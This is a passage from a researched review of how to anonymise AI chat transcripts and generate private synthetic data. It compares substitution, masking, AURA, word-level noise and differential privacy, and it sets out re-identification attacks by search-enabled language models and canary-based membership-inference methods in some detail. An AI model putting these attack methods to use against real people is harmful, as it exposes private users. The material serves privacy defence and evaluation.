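Wen and Li found two reasons why substitution failed. One was that the program sometimes replaced a fact in one passage but missed other passages that conveyed it. If it changes the bat researcher's "motorway bridges" to "railway tunnels" but leaves a later complaint about lorries drowning out the recordings, a reader can still infer that the site was near a road.

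In other cases, models that reasoned step by step detected that a false detail contradicted the rest, treated it as a transcription error, and kept the candidate whom the other details supported. An attacker only needs a candidate who fits much better than anyone else, even if some details don't match.

An invented example shows when this is possible. Suppose the speaker lives in a country of 60 million people, and a transcript contains eight details about them, each true of one person in 20 independently of the others. The data holder replaces two of the details with false ones. If the attacker knew which two were false, only about one other person would fit the remaining six (60 million ÷ 20⁶ ≈ 0.9). But the attacker doesn't know, and any of the 28 possible pairs could be the false one. About 24 other people fit six of the eight details, as the speaker does.

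If the transcript contains 12 details and the holder again replaces two, the expected number of other people who fit the remaining ten is about 0.0003, so the speaker still stands out. Replacing two details can therefore protect someone in a short chat but not in a long one. Replacing more would help, but each replacement makes the transcript less accurate. Substitution changed fewer than one character in 100 in this test, but Wen and Li point out that this figure understates the damage because the changes were to facts.

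Removing risky passages worked about as well and introduced no falsehoods. To find these passages, Wen and Li gave a language model the records of earlier attacks, including the search queries, and had it mark the words that had revealed each person's identity. They then trained a small model to mark similar passages in new transcripts. Unlike Presidio, this model learned from the details attackers had used.

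Mean identification fell even further, to 21.6%, when Wen and Li instructed the attacking models not to identify anyone. A deliberate attacker would leave that instruction out. The instruction also only partly prevents accidental identification by honest researchers. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already retrieved it, so the name would be in the researcher's logs.

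Even a successful substitution can cause harm if the false details point to a real person who had nothing to do with the transcript.

### Masking a transcript and rebuilding it

Li and colleagues tried to protect people while keeping more of what researchers need. Their program, AURA, is closer to rewriting than to surrogate substitution, because it mostly replaces details with broader ones instead of false ones. It works in three stages:

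1. **Finding the risks.** A search-enabled agent tries to identify the speaker of the original transcript. A language model uses the evidence to extend a standard list of eight attributes, such as age, occupation and place of birth. For a scientist, it might add research area or software tools.
2. **Masking.** A language model guesses the listed attributes from the text, rewrites the text to prevent those guesses, and repeats this up to five times. A program then compares the result with the original and masks every passage that changed.
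3. **Rebuilding.** A language model writes four sets of replacements for the masked passages and leaves the rest of the transcript alone. AURA rejects versions that are too specific on more than two of five topics, unless all four fail, and then picks the one that reveals least. How much useful content a version keeps only breaks ties.

AURA's instructions give an example of the intended level of detail. "Teaches cooking classes at a local Italian supermarket chain" is too specific, "works in a service industry" is too vague, and "works in food education and catering" is about right.

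Li and colleagues tested AURA on the 53 Interviewer transcripts that their own attack had linked to a person or a small group. Three models with web search then tried to identify the speakers from the altered versions.

To measure what remained useful, the researchers listed 340 facts about who the participants were and 732 about how they used AI, such as when they checked its output. They paired each fact about a person with each fact about that person's use of AI, which gave 4,758 pairs. A pair survives only if both facts do, so for any one transcript:

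share of pairs kept = share of personal facts kept × share of AI-use facts kept

If a transcript keeps 7 of 10 personal facts and 9 of 10 facts about AI use, it keeps 63% of the pairs that combine one of each. This measure is strict, but it suits research that compares groups, because a researcher can't compare how nurses and lawyers use AI if the transcripts no longer show who is a nurse.

| Method | Identified by GPT-5.1 (of 53) | Identified by GPT-5.4-mini (of 53) | Identified by Gemini-3-Flash (of 53) | Personal facts kept | AI-use facts kept | Pairs kept |
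|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity masking with Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 97.9% | 97.7% | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 97.6% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 88.8% | 97.7% | 87.0% |
| Earlier anonymizer | 11 | 12 | 10 | 67.4% | 95.9% | 66.3% |
| AURA, standard eight attributes (GPT-4.1) | 8 | 14 | 10 | 75.3% | 95.1% | 72.7% |
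| AURA, adapted to each transcript (four versions) | 2–4 | 6–7 | 0–3 | 70–75% | 95–98% | 69–76% |

Masking kept almost all the information, but two of the models could still identify about half of the speakers, and the third could identify three-quarters. Anthropic had already redacted these transcripts before publishing them, so masking was in effect a second round of redaction.

A single careful rewrite by a language model was only slightly safer than masking. Its detailed instructions were to generalise identifying details and change the rest of the transcript as little as possible, but it left too much unchanged.

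The earlier anonymizer, by Robin Staab and colleagues, also guesses attributes and rewrites the text to block the guesses, but it has no rebuilding stage. When AURA used the same eight attributes and the same language model, it was about equally safe and kept 72.7% of pairs instead of 66.3%. The 95% confidence interval for that improvement is 0.1 to 12.7 percentage points, so it could be negligible. Rebuilding seems to preserve information without improving protection. Most of the extra protection came from first attacking each transcript to find the details that exposed the speaker.

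The adapted versions lost few facts about AI use but about a quarter or more of the facts about the person. This loss is hard to avoid because researchers compare groups by occupation and training, and attackers search for the same details.

Human raters judged that AURA had introduced something false into 16 of 122 passages, or 13%. The other rewriting methods, each tested on 16 passages, did worse. The anonymizer introduced errors in three, the detailed rewrite in five and the brief one in eight.

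The evidence for AURA is weaker because its designers ran the test and used the same instructions for the attacks that guided AURA and the attacks that tested it. The overlap was smaller for two of the four adapted versions, whose guiding attacks used a model that was not among the three in the test. These versions did about as well as the others.

The full results also omit results for the unaltered transcripts. An earlier attack identified all 53 speakers, but each of the three models might have missed some of them even without a defence, so some of the apparent protection may come from the attacker's failures. This affects comparisons between the methods less, because all were tested against the same attackers.

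The sample is also small. Seven identifications out of 53 are compatible with a true rate between 5.5% and 25.3%, and zero out of 53 is compatible with a true rate as high as 6.7%.

Cost could be an obstacle for a large dataset. Li's earlier attacks cost less than 50 cents per interview. At that price, attacking a million conversations would cost up to $500,000 before any rewriting began. The agent's search queries would also send details from private conversations to a search provider. The holder can do the rewriting on its own computers, since AURA worked about as well with models that anyone can download.

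### Adding noise to every word

AURA has no mathematical guarantee, so Li and colleagues compared it with a program that applies differential privacy to each word by choosing replacements partly at random. A lower value of the privacy parameter, epsilon, makes the choice more random. Because the guarantee covers only single words, it is much weaker for a whole transcript than a guarantee with the same epsilon that covers a person's entire record.

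| Epsilon per word | Identified by GPT-5.1 (of 53) | Identified by GPT-5.4-mini (of 53) | Identified by Gemini-3-Flash (of 53) | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14.1% |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 51.2% |
| 70 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 56.4% |
| 100 | 11 | 13 | 3 | 55.2% |
| 120 | 11 | 13 | 6 | 59.1% |
| 140 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3% |

At an epsilon of 10, nobody could identify a speaker or learn anything else from the text. One passage began "compassion anderson hz". At 50 and above, the text became partly readable, and attackers began to recover identities. From 70 upwards, the method kept less information than the adapted versions of AURA and was no safer against any attacker.

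All three attackers identified fewer people at an epsilon of 140 than at 120, although the text at 140 had less noise. This is probably due to chance, which is another reason to give little weight to differences of two or three transcripts.

Random replacement damages the text by also changing words that identify nobody, while AURA changes only the passages that seem likely to identify someone. However, any identifying passage that AURA misses stays in the transcript.

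### When the attacker already knows something

Xin and colleagues considered an attacker, such as a colleague or neighbour, who already knows more about a person in the data than a stranger with a search engine would. In their example, the attacker knows that a woman goes to a book club, sleeps in and recently lost her job as a physical therapist. The attacker uses these facts to find her medical record, which reveals her depressed mood and marijuana use.

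Xin and colleagues split each record into single claims and gave the attacker reworded versions of three of them. A program found the altered record that best matched these claims. A language model then compared that record with the person's original record, claim by claim, and scored how much of the original it still revealed.

The attack was tested on WildChat conversations and on MedQA, a set of patient descriptions from US medical licensing exams. The attacker could still recover 74% of the information in the MedQA descriptions after Microsoft's commercial tool for removing personal information had processed them, because the tool changed the wording but left most of the meaning intact. New records generated by a model trained on the originals, without differential privacy, still revealed 48% of the information.

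These percentages measure how much of a record's content survives, so a score of 74% doesn't mean that the attacker identified 74% of the patients. The attacker also starts out knowing three facts from the record. Harmless and sensitive facts count equally, so a perfect score would require removing even the symptoms that a medical researcher wants to study. But the test does cover attackers who already know something about the person, whom web-search tests leave out. A colleague of Marta Velling, for example, might recognise her message to the gambling helpline even with every name changed.

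Among the methods that edit existing records, the anonymizer by Staab and colleagues again protected people best in this test, but it did less well on facts outside its fixed list of attributes. This is consistent with the AURA results, where extending the list made the largest difference.

### Changing the story as well as the details

In psychiatric histories, the events themselves often identify the patient. In *Anonpsy*, Lim and Kim (2026) tried to change the events while keeping the illness the same. Their program turns a case history into a diagram of symptoms, diagnoses, treatments and past events, with links showing what caused or treated what. It then alters the patient's age, the circumstances around each symptom and the exact test results. Rules keep these changes medically plausible. For example, the new age must still fit the diagnosis. Finally, a language model writes a new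 history from the altered diagram.

Anonpsy avoids one of the problems in AgentDoxx. A program that edits text has to find every sentence that reflects a fact, but Anonpsy generates the whole text again from the diagram, so one change to the diagram can carry through the entire history.

Lim and Kim tested Anonpsy on 90 case histories from a published psychiatric casebook. For comparison, the same language model rewrote each case without a diagram, following careful instructions and correcting its own output once. Five psychiatrists judged 20 of the cases and GPT-5 judged all 90. Anonpsy preserved the diagnoses, and its versions were much less similar to the originals and harder to recognise than the plain rewrites.

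The casebook contains teaching material, and the tests measured whether a rewritten case resembled its original, not whether someone could find a patient. Anonpsy also keeps the order of events and the time between them, because many psychiatric diagnoses depend on how long symptoms last. But these intervals can help someone single out a patient, as they can with hospital admissions.

### What selected samples say about ordinary users

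Researchers chose the transcripts in the two main tests because someone had already identified the speakers or the people they were based on. This is a sensible way to compare defences, because failing to identify a speaker is evidence that a defence works only if the speaker could be identified from the original transcript. Because of this selection, however, neither 34.2% after substitution nor 75% after masking estimates the risk to an ordinary chatbot user.

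The 53 transcripts came from the Interviewer dataset's 1,250, so the 26 to 40 speakers who were still identifiable after masking are roughly 2.1–3.2% of all participants. For the adapted versions of AURA, the figure is at most 0.6%. These estimates assume that the other 1,197 participants are safe, which would no longer be true against a better attacker. They also apply only to participants who described their work at length to an interviewer that asked for details.

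No such conversion is possible for AgentDoxx, because everyone in it had chosen to discuss themselves in public. Even within this group, the risk varied by occupation. On average across all the attackers, they correctly named 51% of professors with high confidence, but only 6% of actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's employer, research topic and publications together point to one person, while many actors share the credits of the same film. Most chatbot users have neither publications nor film credits, so a stranger would probably find them harder to identify.

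None of these studies tested evaluation logs or red-team data. In a log, a company's name may appear in a web address, an email domain, a file path and the text of a downloaded page, often in slightly different forms. A substitution program would have to find and change all of them, and in AgentDoxx, missing one passage could be enough to identify someone.

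## What do wholly generated transcripts reveal about the real ones?

Anyone who edits a real transcript has to find everything in it that could identify someone. Generating entirely new conversations avoids that search, but Xin and colleagues found that these conversations can still carry information from the real ones.

### How a real chat leaves traces

The developer usually fine-tunes a general language model on the real transcripts, which means training it further until it predicts their words well. The developer then repeatedly gives the model a short prompt, such as "Write a conversation with a gambling helpline", and publishes the generated transcripts. The real transcripts and the fine-tuned model stay private.

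Fine-tuning makes every training transcript slightly more probable under the model. If Marta Velling's message is in the training data, the model becomes slightly more likely to write "borrowed against his flat" after "my brother". The published chats may never repeat her sentence, but across 100,000 of them, some of her word combinations may appear more often than they otherwise would. An attacker who already has her message, or can guess its wording, can look for that difference.

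### Finding traces in the published text

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker can learn from synthetic text alone. They fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B separately on two public collections, SST-2 (43,296 film review excerpts) and AG News (120,000 news articles), and generated as many synthetic texts as there were real ones in each. The output was realistic enough to be useful, since a classifier trained on the synthetic reviews could tell positive from negative ones 91.5% of the time, compared with 92.3% for one trained on real reviews.

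For each collection, the researchers prepared 1,000 canaries, artificial records that testers plant in a dataset. They added about half to the training data, 12 times each, and the attacker had to work out which ones had been added.

The best attack counts pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text and uses the counts to estimate how probable a canary is:

P(canary) = P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₂) × … × P(wₖ | wₖ₋₁)

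P(w₂ | w₁) = (count of "w₁ w₂" + 1) / (count of w₁ + V)

V is the number of different words in the synthetic text. Adding 1 to each pair's count prevents a pair that never occurs from making the whole product zero. Suppose "borrowed" occurs 200 times, "against" follows it 19 times, and V is 9,800. The estimate for that pair is (19 + 1)/(200 + 9,800), or 0.002.

One canary changes each of these estimates very little, but the changes multiply across a text. A text of 50 words has 49 pairs of adjacent words, and if each pair becomes 1% more probable, the whole text becomes 63% more probable (1.01⁴⁹ ≈ 1.63).

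Some texts score highly only because they use common words. To correct for this, the attacker trains four more generators, two with the canary in their data and two without, and compares the results:

score = P(canary) in the published text / average P(canary) in the other four sets of text

The table gives two measures of the attacker's success. The ranking score is the chance that the attacker rates a planted canary above one that the researchers left out, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The detection rate is the share of planted canaries that the attacker finds while wrongly picking 1% of the left-out ones.

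| Collection and type of canary | Ranking score, attack on the model | Ranking score, synthetic text only | Detection rate, attack on the model | Detection rate, synthetic text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, real excerpts | 0.91 | 0.74 | 14.8% | 10.4% |
| SST-2, unusual generated text | 1.00 | 0.62 | 97.2% | 4.2% |
| AG News, real excerpts | 0.99 | 0.68 | 94.1% | 5.0% |
| AG News, unusual generated text | 1.00 | 0.65 | 95.5% | 4.9% |

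An attacker who could query the model was nearly always right. An attacker with only the synthetic text did much worse, but still clearly better than guessing. Meeus and colleagues estimate that a canary would have to occur 8 to 16 times as often to be as exposed through the text as through the model, so keeping the model private is a substantial protection.

A developer could easily overlook this kind of leak. In the attack's most confident case, the longest passage that the canary shared with any synthetic text was 52 of its 296 characters, and it came from a photo caption, so a search for copied sentences would have found little. Attacks that looked for the synthetic texts most similar to the canary also did poorly, with ranking scores between 0.51 and 0.60. Distance tests on synthetic tables have the same weakness.

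The attacker in these tests knew things that few real attackers would, including the rest of the private data, the training settings and the prompts. The 12 repetitions also made the canaries easier to detect than a message that someone sends once.

### Why the strangest canaries make poor tests

Testers have usually chosen canaries that are as odd as possible, such as strings of random words. Models memorise odd text well because they can't predict it from the rest of their training data. The standard measure of oddness is perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that attacks on the model improve steadily as the canary's perplexity rises.

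Attacks on synthetic text, by contrast, became less accurate once the canaries passed a certain perplexity, until they were no better than guessing. A model prompted for a film review won't start writing random words, so it never reaches the point where it would continue with the memorised string. A developer who tested with such canaries might take the failed attacks as evidence that the published text was safe, even though the canaries never had a chance to appear in it.

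Meeus and colleagues therefore built canaries that begin like ordinary text and end strangely. The model would write something like the beginning anyway, and it can then continue into the part it has memorised. On the film reviews, 50-word canaries with 30 ordinary words at the start had a ranking score of 0.76, compared with 0.74 for wholly ordinary canaries and 0.67 for wholly generated ones of the same overall perplexity. On the news articles, the best mixed canaries scored 0.72, compared with 0.68 for wholly ordinary canaries and 0.69 for wholly generated ones.

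These gains are modest, and they disappear when the attacker must keep false alarms low. At a 1% false alarm rate, wholly ordinary canaries were the easiest to detect in the reviews, and wholly generated ones were the easiest in the news. The mixed design is still sensible for testing transcripts, because many real messages follow the same pattern. People tend to open a helpline chat in similar ways and then add details that nobody else would.

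### A stronger attack on the same kind of text

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google (2026) suspected that counting word pairs misses most of what leaks. They fine-tuned the model Gemma 3 on about 466,000 emails that a US regulator had made public from the collapsed energy company Enron, then had it write 100,000 new ones.

Their attacker trains a second language model on the synthetic emails and then asks how much more probable a canary has become:

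score = log P(canary | model trained on the synthetic emails) − log P(canary | original model)

The second model can pick up faint changes in topic, style and word pairs. The attacker also needs only the one set of emails the developer publishes, and doesn't have to train comparison generators on nearly identical private data.

Mitchell and colleagues also changed how testers make canaries. They asked a language model for a plausible email from an American energy company of the period and varied its temperature, which controls how often it chooses improbable words. At 0.8 the canaries read like normal office email, but at 2.0 they start sensibly and then become incoherent. In each test, they added 3,000 canaries to the training data and held out another 3,000 for comparison.

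| Type of canary | Word-pair attack, 10 repetitions | New attack, 10 repetitions | New attack, 3 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Enron emails | 1.4% | 12.3% | Not tested |
| Ordinary beginning, unusual ending | 1.8% | 17.2% | 2.1% |
| Generated at temperature 0.8 | 1.2% | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| Generated at temperature 2.0 | 1.5% | 32.7% | 2.4% |
| Random words | 1.3% | 2.4% | Not tested |

The figures are detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate, so an attacker who guessed at random would score 1%. The word-pair attack scored barely above that. Mitchell and colleagues ran it without comparison generators, which made it weaker than the version Meeus and colleagues used.

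The new attack also recovered content. When the researchers gave the second model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a canary, it predicted the next ten correctly or nearly correctly more often for planted canaries than for the others. Someone who knew how a message began could therefore sometimes learn what came next from published text that was entirely synthetic.

The published pseudocode lists the planted canaries among the second model's training data, which would invalidate the test. But according to the written description, that model was trained only on the synthetic emails, and the low detection rates after three repetitions fit this description better.

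Someone who mentioned a problem once was much harder to detect than someone who returned to it in ten chats. Repetition leaves red-team data especially exposed, because a few workers wrote most of the attacks in Anthropic's 2022 dataset and presumably reused their favourite phrases.

Generated canaries also contain nobody's data, so a developer can plant them in the real training run, read them and repeat them freely. They lowered the quality of the synthetic text somewhat when Mitchell and colleagues replaced 6.4% of the training emails with them, but a routine test would need fewer.

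The result of any such test depends on the tester's choices. Haney and colleagues found attacks on synthetic tables much more successful when they designed the canaries for the particular dataset and generator. A developer who wants a limit that holds even against attacks nobody has tried needs a generator with that guarantee built in.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy compares two versions of a dataset, V and V′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A program M satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible outputs O,

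Pr[M(V) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(V′) ∈ O] + δ

and the same holds with V and V′ exchanged. This is the standard form, which Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, also use. If δ (delta) is zero, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with Marta's message in the data as without it.

This limits what an attacker can conclude. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds that her message was in the data, after seeing the output, are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of those two probabilities. The ratio is at most e^ε. An attacker who starts with even odds therefore ends up with a certainty of at most

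e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

| Epsilon | Largest possible ratio | Maximum certainty, starting from 50% | Maximum certainty, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 74.9% |

An epsilon of 1 leaves the attacker with real doubt, but at 8, someone who already had reason to suspect that Marta used the helpline, such as her brother, could become nearly certain without violating the guarantee. The guarantee only sets an upper limit on the leak, and the actual leak may be far smaller, but at 8 the limit is too high to rule out a serious one.

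Delta allows a small chance that the ratio exceeds its limit. Bao and colleagues set it at one in a million for datasets of around a million records. A program that published each record in full with a probability of one in a million would satisfy the definition, and from a million records it would publish one on average. Real generators don't work this way, but this example shows why delta should be much smaller than 1 divided by the number of records.

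### One word, one conversation or one person

An epsilon means little until the developer states the unit of privacy, or what counts as a record. The unit can be a word, a conversation or everything one person has written.

If a developer protects each conversation at an epsilon of 1, a user with 40 conversations in the data is guaranteed only an epsilon of 40. Removing one conversation can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e¹, so removing all 40 can change it by a factor of up to e⁴⁰. A guarantee that weak allows an attacker to be practically certain whether the user is in the data. To give the user an epsilon of 1 this way, the developer would have to protect each conversation at an epsilon of 1/40, or 0.025.

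Even light users lose much of their privacy protection. WildChat has about five conversations per IP address, and at an epsilon of 5 an attacker's maximum certainty is already 99.3%.

Protecting smaller units makes the problem much worse. If a program protects each word at an epsilon of 10, the guarantee for a 1,000-word transcript is an epsilon of 10,000. In the comparison with AURA, a program with this setting turned interviews into gibberish, so a guarantee can be formally worthless for a whole transcript even when the text reveals nothing.

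A privacy guarantee for each user gives weaker protection to someone who appears in several users' chats. If Marta, her mother and Tom's flatmate all write to the helpline about Tom's debts, an epsilon of 1 for each user becomes an epsilon of 3 for Tom. Evaluation logs often have no user, so a developer might apply the guarantee to each test run instead. An outsider whose details turn up in ten runs would then have ten times the stated epsilon.

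### Three ways to generate text under the guarantee

Private fine-tuning keeps the usual pipeline and changes the training. As Mitchell and colleagues describe it, each training step works like this:

1. The program picks a random batch, in which every record has the same chance of being included.
2. For each record, it calculates the gradient, the change to the model's parameters that would make that record more probable. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit, C.
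3. It adds up the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and updates the model.

In symbols, with σ setting the amount of noise:

update = Σ clip(gradient of each record, C) + N(0, σ²C²)

The limit stops an unusual chat from changing the model more than an ordinary one can, and the noise hides whatever influence is left. The developer can then generate as much text as it likes without weakening the guarantee, because the text depends on the real chats only through the model.

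Mitchell and colleagues tried this with so little noise that the formal guarantee was practically meaningless, yet attacks on the model became markedly less successful. Only the canaries they generated themselves still revealed a leak they considered serious, so testing with older canaries would have made an unsafe setting look safe.

Combining predictions privately leaves the model unchanged. A program might divide the real chats into 200 groups, give each group to a copy of the model, and have each copy predict the next word of a new chat. It averages the 200 predictions, adds noise, picks a word, and repeats the process for the next word. Each real chat affects only one of the 200 predictions, but every word uses up some of the privacy budget, the total epsilon that the developer will allow. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) mention such methods in *DP-RFT* but left them out of their experiments.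 They point out that these methods, like private fine-tuning, require feeding the real text to a language model, which regulations may forbid.

Private Evolution avoids that. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, describes the version for text:

1. A language model writes a set of candidate texts without seeing any real ones.
2. Another program converts the candidates and the real texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
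3. Each real text votes for the candidate closest to it in meaning.
4. The program adds noise to the vote counts and keeps the candidates that did well.
5. The language model writes variations on these, and the next round of voting begins.

Marta's message might count as a vote for a candidate about a husband who hides his betting slips. It would raise that candidate's count by one, which the noise would conceal, and the model that writes the chats would never receive her words. The weakness is that votes can only select from candidates the model generates on its own.

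Researchers first developed Private Evolution for images, according to *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026), which also notes active interest from industry. Some newer versions use the votes differently. *SelPE* (2026) uses its privacy budget on a small number of selections, each of which influences everything the model writes afterwards. Xu and colleagues replace the votes with noisy similarity scores and use them as the reward to train the language model with reinforcement learning.

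### Results on real chat data

Xu and colleagues tested two of these methods on WildChat. They generated 2,000 conversations with each, trained the small language model GPT-2 on them, and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token in real conversations it hadn't seen. For comparison, they trained GPT-2 on 2,000 real conversations, using private fine-tuning for the columns with an epsilon.

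| What GPT-2 learned from | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 4 | No privacy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats from a model with no guidance from real data | 33.0% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Private Evolution | 43.5% | 43.6% | 42.4% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 45.0% | 45.4% | 45.3% |
| Real chats | 47.1% | 48.0% | 51.0% |

At an epsilon of 1, a model trained on the synthetic chats scored within about two points of one trained privately on the real chats and six points of one trained on them in the ordinary way. With BERT-Small, another small model, training on synthetic chats at the same epsilon scored much higher than private training on real chats (13.9% against 5.3%) but well below ordinary training on real chats (19.6%).

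Removing the noise altogether hardly helped either synthetic method. This is good for privacy, but it also suggests that something other than noise limits these methods, which capture only a broad impression of the real chats even without it. The test rewards predicting common words, so it can't show whether the synthetic data preserves rare conversations, which matters a great deal for safety research.

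The epsilon here covers one conversation, so a frequent user has a weaker guarantee than the one in the table. Xu and colleagues also rewarded the model for matching real chats in turn length and in how much the turns overlap in wording. A developer who copied the method would have to make sure that noise covers these comparisons too, because they also use the real data.

Bao and colleagues worked on a harder version of the problem, in which users' text never leaves their devices. Each device converts one text into an embedding and assigns it to a group of texts with similar meanings. A random share of the users report their group in encrypted form, and the system discards groups with too few reports (the minimum was between 30 and 60 in the main experiments). Statistical offices protect printed tables with the same kind of minimum count. The system then averages the embeddings in each remaining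 group, adds noise, and converts the result back into text.

They tried this on user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M with an epsilon of 4. Of the generated texts, 96% were close in meaning to a common real one, and 82% of the common real texts had a generated text close to them. Private Evolution scored 92% and 80%. Without a final step in which GPT-2 paraphrased the output, only 31% of the generated texts were close to a real one.

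These scores cover only common texts, those with at least about 100 others near them in meaning. Bao and colleagues left out rare texts on purpose. They point out that differential privacy doesn't stop a generator from producing something very similar to a rare real text. It guarantees only that the generator would have been almost as likely to do so if that text had never been in the data. That would be little comfort to Marta if a published chat mentioned a loan like Tom's, because her family couldn't tell it was a coincidence.

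Discarding small groups makes it very unlikely that the output contains a close match to a rare text. With a method that does this, the chance was around one in 100,000. With Private Evolution, it was higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude.

### Testing the guarantee itself

*Canaries in the Bank*, by Aketi, Ullah and Gade of Meta (2026), examines how much of the permitted leak an attacker can actually obtain from Private Evolution. The researchers set the privacy guarantee to cover all of a user's records together. Their program averages the votes of those records and caps the result, so a user with 64 reviews can have no more influence than a user with one. This protects the user with 40 conversations without dividing epsilon by 40.

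The attacker runs the server and follows the rules, but wants to know whether a particular user took part. It replaces 64 of the 8,192 candidates with texts designed to attract that user's votes, then checks whether they receive more votes than expected. Aketi and colleagues tested this attack on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses and on tweets, with a guarantee of 1.695 for a single round of voting.

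The best attack on real users showed an epsilon of at least 0.68. With invented users whose records were random strings, this rose to 1.11. Under the guarantee, an attacker who starts with even odds can become at most about 84% certain. The attacks correspond to about 66% for real users and 75% for invented ones. The measured leak for ordinary text was therefore well below the limit. But the limit wasn't wildly pessimistic, and a developer who chose an epsilon of 8 because they believed real leaks are always negligible would be taking a risk.

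Each further round of voting uses more of the privacy budget, so the total for a complete run exceeds 1.695. On the other hand, this attacker could plant candidates and see the noisy vote counts. A developer who runs the voting internally and publishes only the finished chats gives outsiders much less information.

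## Which harms remain when no record can be traced to its source?

Differential privacy and the tests described so far limit what published text reveals about one record in the original data. They don't prevent harm from facts about groups, or protect real people who happen to resemble an invented speaker or whom many users mention. They also apply to one release at a time and don't cover the private files the developer keeps.

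### Learning about people from a pattern

Synthetic data is useful because it preserves patterns, and anyone can apply a pattern to a person who fits it. Suppose a lender trains a classifier on synthetic chats from a gambling helpline and runs it on emails from loan applicants. If the chats are realistic, the classifier may learn how people write when hiding gambling debts. It would work just as well on applicants who have never contacted the helpline.

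*Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) uses the term "predictive privacy harm" for the harm of inferring facts that a person never disclosed. One of its examples is the US retailer Target, which inferred from a teenager's shopping that she was pregnant.

Researchers disagree about whether such an inference counts as disclosure. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) describes a parable in which a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Mary, a smoker, then has to pay more for insurance whether or not her data was in the study, so Dwork attributes the harm to the finding and not to her participation. Mary also benefits, because the finding persuades her to join a programme to stop smoking. Differential privacy limits only the harm that comes from taking part in the study.

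An older definition, by the statistician Tore Dalenius, leads to the opposite conclusion. Under it, a release causes a disclosure if it lets someone determine a value more accurately than they could without it. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (Cormode, 2010) showed that differentially private data can fail this standard. The paper's attack infers a private characteristic, such as occupation, from noisy counts of how often each of its values occurs with each visible characteristic, such as age or education. With five characteristics and an epsilon of 0.5, the noise typically changes a count by about 10, which hides any one person but barely affects a count of 5,000.

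In a survey of 10,108 internet users, Cormode's program predicted the occupations of roughly 1,700 people with more than 80% confidence. Across the data Cormode tested, predictions with that much confidence were right up to 85% of the time. In another survey, the program was about as accurate for people whose records it had not used. Cormode argues that this is still an attack because the attacker gets a free predictor that would otherwise require an expensive study. In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang also treat accurate inference from other people's records as a possible disclosure.

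The dispute resurfaced when the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy. Critics predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses, and found that the protected census data worked as well for this as the older data. They concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied that calling such a prediction a violation would be "to define science to be a privacy attack". They argued that the prediction describes a name and a neighbourhood, and can change if the voter moves.

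Both sides accept the same facts but compare the release with different alternatives. Dwork compares it with the same release minus Mary's data, and Dalenius with no release at all. Dalenius's comparison is awkward because, as *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out, it counts any general knowledge that people gain from the data as a violation. But *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) notes that the analysis goes ahead in both of Dwork's cases, and that someone might strongly prefer that it hadn't. A developer can therefore use Dwork's comparison to judge whether it is safe to include one person's chats, but not whether to publish the data at all.

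The panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues agreed that attribute disclosure is meaningful only for people in the data, and that protecting groups requires a broader ethical framework, which it did not offer. The panel was made up of technical specialists, with no patient representatives or ethics committee members. *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (2025) takes a middle position, counting harmful predictions even when nobody intends an attack, as in advertising, but only if they arise because the person they concern was in the data.

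A developer has to separate leaks from things people already know. Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2024), in *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data*, found that some apparent disclosures in a synthetic Polish survey were things people could already guess. Of the 92 people aged 19, 91 were single, so anyone could guess a 19-year-old's marital status without the data. Comparing predictions for people inside and outside the data also helps, but the usual tests assume the data are a sample from a larger population (*How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?*, 2026). A developer that fits its generator to every user's chats has nobody outside the data to compare, so it would need to leave some users' chats out.

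More noise is a poor remedy for group inference, because noise strong enough to hide a pattern from attackers would also hide it from researchers. A developer can instead decide which inferences would be harmful and test for those. *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) proposes measuring how much better an attacker can predict chosen sensitive facts after a release than before it. The developer can then leave out certain topics or require researchers to agree not to apply what they learn to individuals, though it can't enforce that agreement on people who download a public file anonymously.

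Inaccurate patterns can also hurt people. In *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) warn that even synthetic data derived directly from real data can misrepresent reality if its makers rely on bad assumptions. For example, a synthetic version of Anthropic's 2022 red-team dataset could attribute the habits of the few most active crowdworkers to everyone who shared their background.

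### When an invented person resembles a real one

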